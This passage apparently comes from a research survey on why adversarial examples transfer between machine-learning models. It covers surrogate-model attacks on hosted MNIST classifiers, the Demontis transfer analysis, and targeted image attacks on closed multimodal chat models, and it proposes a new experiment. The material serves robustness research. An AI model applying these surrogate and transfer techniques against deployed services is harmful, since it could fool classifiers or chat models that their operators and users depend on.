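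*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) used the same tree attack and a region-based attack on classifiers of sensor data, and reported that examples made on a neural network transferred better. As before, both the source models and the attacks differed.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) extends the comparison to large pre-trained networks that make predictions from tables of data. On one dataset, adversarial examples made on one of these networks, TabICL, lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 56.7%, making TabICL a better surrogate for XGBoost than other tree models were. Classical models were also mostly good surrogates for the new networks, but success varied a lot between pairs of models.

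### A surrogate built from 800 answers

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them on MNIST and hosted online. They started with 100 digit images and used the service to label each one. They trained a surrogate on these labels, used its gradients to make an altered copy of every image, got labels for the copies from the service, and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the number of images, so three rounds took 800 queries in total and six took 6,400. They then ran the one-step attack on the surrogate with ε = 0.3.

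| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon's error | Google's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

Both services misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, like the simpler surrogate, which probably explains why that surrogate did so well against it with few queries. An ε of 0.3 is a big change for a digit image, and the services were easier targets than a modern neural network would be.

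Adversarial examples that fool an exact copy of a model also fool the model itself. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) extracted copies that computed the same function as their target networks apart from rounding errors, and examples made with 20 steps of PGD on the copies fooled the originals every time. Provably minimal examples should also transfer, unless rounding errors leave them on the wrong side of the target's decision boundary.

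### What makes a good surrogate

Most surrogates are far from perfect copies, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what an attacker should look for in one. If the target's loss is close to a straight line over the distance involved, an L2 attack of size ε on the surrogate raises the target's loss by about

ε · S · R

where S is the length of the target's gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. S measures how fragile the target is, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. R is 1 if the gradients point the same way, as they do when the attacker has the target itself, and 0 if they are at right angles.

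In the two-model example, S is √10, or about 3.16, and R is (3 × 3 − 1 × 1)/10 = 0.8. The step of 0.63 therefore lowers the target's score by 1.6, from 2 to 0.4. To make up for an R of 0.8, the attacker has to go 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far, which gives the 0.79 in the table.

Their third measure, V, depends only on the surrogate. It is the variance of the loss at a given input across surrogates trained on different samples of the same data. If V is large, the maximum an attack reaches may exist only because of the particular training sample, like the band from 1 to 2 in the tree example.

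Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the targets. They trained a complex and a simpler version of each kind of surrogate, usually making the simpler one by penalising large weights more heavily. The table shows the average error that each surrogate's examples caused across 12 targets, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2.

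| Surrogate | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier (another linear model) | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

The simpler version was the better surrogate in all five cases, and it usually had a lower V. Training it on a fifth of the data changed its average by at most eight percentage points. R also predicted transfer well, where transfer is the target's error under a transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack. Across pairs of models, R's correlation with this ratio was 0.91 on the digits and 0.69 on Android malware detectors.

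The simpler models were harder to attack directly. For two sample digits, changes of 0.45 and 0.95 were enough to fool the complex linear SVM, while the simpler one required 1.7 and 2.35. An attacker who chose the surrogate that could be fooled with the smallest changes would have picked the one whose adversarial examples transferred worse. Networks with a little adversarial training likewise make better surrogates than ordinary networks.

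The formula doesn't apply to random forests, because they have no gradient. At an L2 limit of 1, attacks from every surrogate fooled them on 43% to 54% of the digits, compared with at most 14% for the neural networks. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross such a threshold in many trees at once. On the malware data, where the attack could change only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool.

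All these attacks sought the most confident mistake within the limit. Demontis and colleagues chose that goal over minimum distortion because they considered it widely accepted that confident examples transfer better, and they illustrated the difference with a drawing instead of an experiment. Their results are good evidence about which surrogate to use, but they don't show how much transferability an attacker loses by looking for the nearest example instead.

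### Features that every model learns

Formulas like ε · S · R describe transfer but don't explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises one explanation, from 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that vulnerability is a property of the dataset more than of any training method. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label but can be erased or reversed by a small change. If a faint texture appears in most pictures of dogs, any classifier that learns to use it will be more accurate, whatever its architecture. Adding the texture to a picture of a cat can then fool all of those classifiers.

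Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the adversarial examples around an input spanned a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models shared a significant part of it. The two models' decision boundaries were also close together, in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones. When two boundaries nearly coincide, an example that crosses one only has to go slightly further to cross the other.

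Shared features don't fully explain transfer. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which adversarial examples don't transfer, even though the models are vulnerable to direct attacks. The digit results of Demontis and colleagues count against the claim that the data alone determines transfer. Their complex and simpler linear SVMs learned from the same images, but examples made on the complex one caused errors of 22% on other models, while those made on the simpler one caused errors of 69%. A reasonable reading is that an adversarial example can use both patterns that most models learn and patterns that arose by chance in one model's training, and that only the shared patterns carry over. An attacker who minimises the distance on one model has no reason to prefer the shared patterns.

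Shared features also don't guarantee that two models make the same mistake. According to the cybersecurity survey, earlier work on large image models found that transferred examples often caused an error but rarely produced the specific wrong label the attacker had chosen. With only two classes, such as malware and harmless software, any error produces the label the attacker wanted.

### Chat models that accept images

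Recent attacks on commercial chat models mostly aim for a chosen wrong answer. A common method changes an image until a surrogate model's image encoder gives it features like those of a different picture, in the hope that the commercial model's encoder will do the same. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to change the image, so this is a gradient attack.

Whether an adversarial example transfers between models seems to depend mainly on their encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attached several robustly trained encoders to the open system LLaVA and made adversarial examples for image captioning and for questions about images. The examples transferred well among encoders based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and between two encoders from another family, AdvXL. They transferred poorly from one group to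 the other, although every system used the same language model. This makes attacks harder for someone who doesn't know which encoder a company uses.

One way around that is to use several different surrogates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) instead adjusts the gradients and the features that the attack tries to match. It reports better transfer to most of its targets even when the surrogates were not very varied, with particularly clear gains on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looks for a single change that works on many images, and is presented as the first study of such targeted attacks on closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against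 Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) continued this line of work in October.

These methods are hard to rank because papers test them in different ways. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that research on transfer lacked a standard way to evaluate attacks, even for ordinary image classifiers, so published comparisons may be biased.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

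There seems to be no published test of whether provably minimal examples transfer less well than PGD examples of the same size. Carlini and colleagues used their minimal examples to evaluate adversarial training. The closest comparison is in *TREND*, but its low-confidence examples came from gradient attacks and were not proven minimal. They were also smaller than the examples that transferred better.

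To compare the attacks fairly at the same distortion size, the test has to extend the minimal example past the decision boundary, because at exactly the minimum distortion both it and PGD could at best reach the boundary. The test should also measure distortion in L2, since transfer to commercial services closely follows L2 distance.

Exact search under L2 is possible on small networks, such as the MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units on which Croce and Hein checked their region search. A researcher could train ten of these on different samples of the data and use each in turn as the source, with the other nine as targets. For every test image, the researcher would fix one L2 size, somewhat above the minimum distortion, and make four changes of that size:

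| Change | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Extended minimal | Find the nearest adversarial example exactly, then continue in the same direction |
| Exact, most confident | Use a solver to find the largest error margin at this size |
| PGD | Follow the gradient from several random starts |
| Control | Move in a random direction |

If minimal examples extended past the decision boundary fool the other networks as often as PGD's examples do, their only weakness is that they stop at the boundary, which an attacker can fix by going farther in the same direction. If they fool the other networks less often, minimal examples tend to lie in directions peculiar to the source network.

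The solver's most confident example always has at least as large an error margin on the source model as PGD's example does. If it still transfers less often, the extra searching has found quirks of the source's training, and PGD's failure to find them is an advantage. If it transfers more often, exact search would be worth the extra computation even for an attacker who can't inspect the target, at least when the source model is small.

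The answer may depend on how smooth the source model is, so the experiment should include both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On a purely linear source model, the first three changes are identical. The more nonlinear a network is between an image and its nearest adversarial example, the more they can differ.
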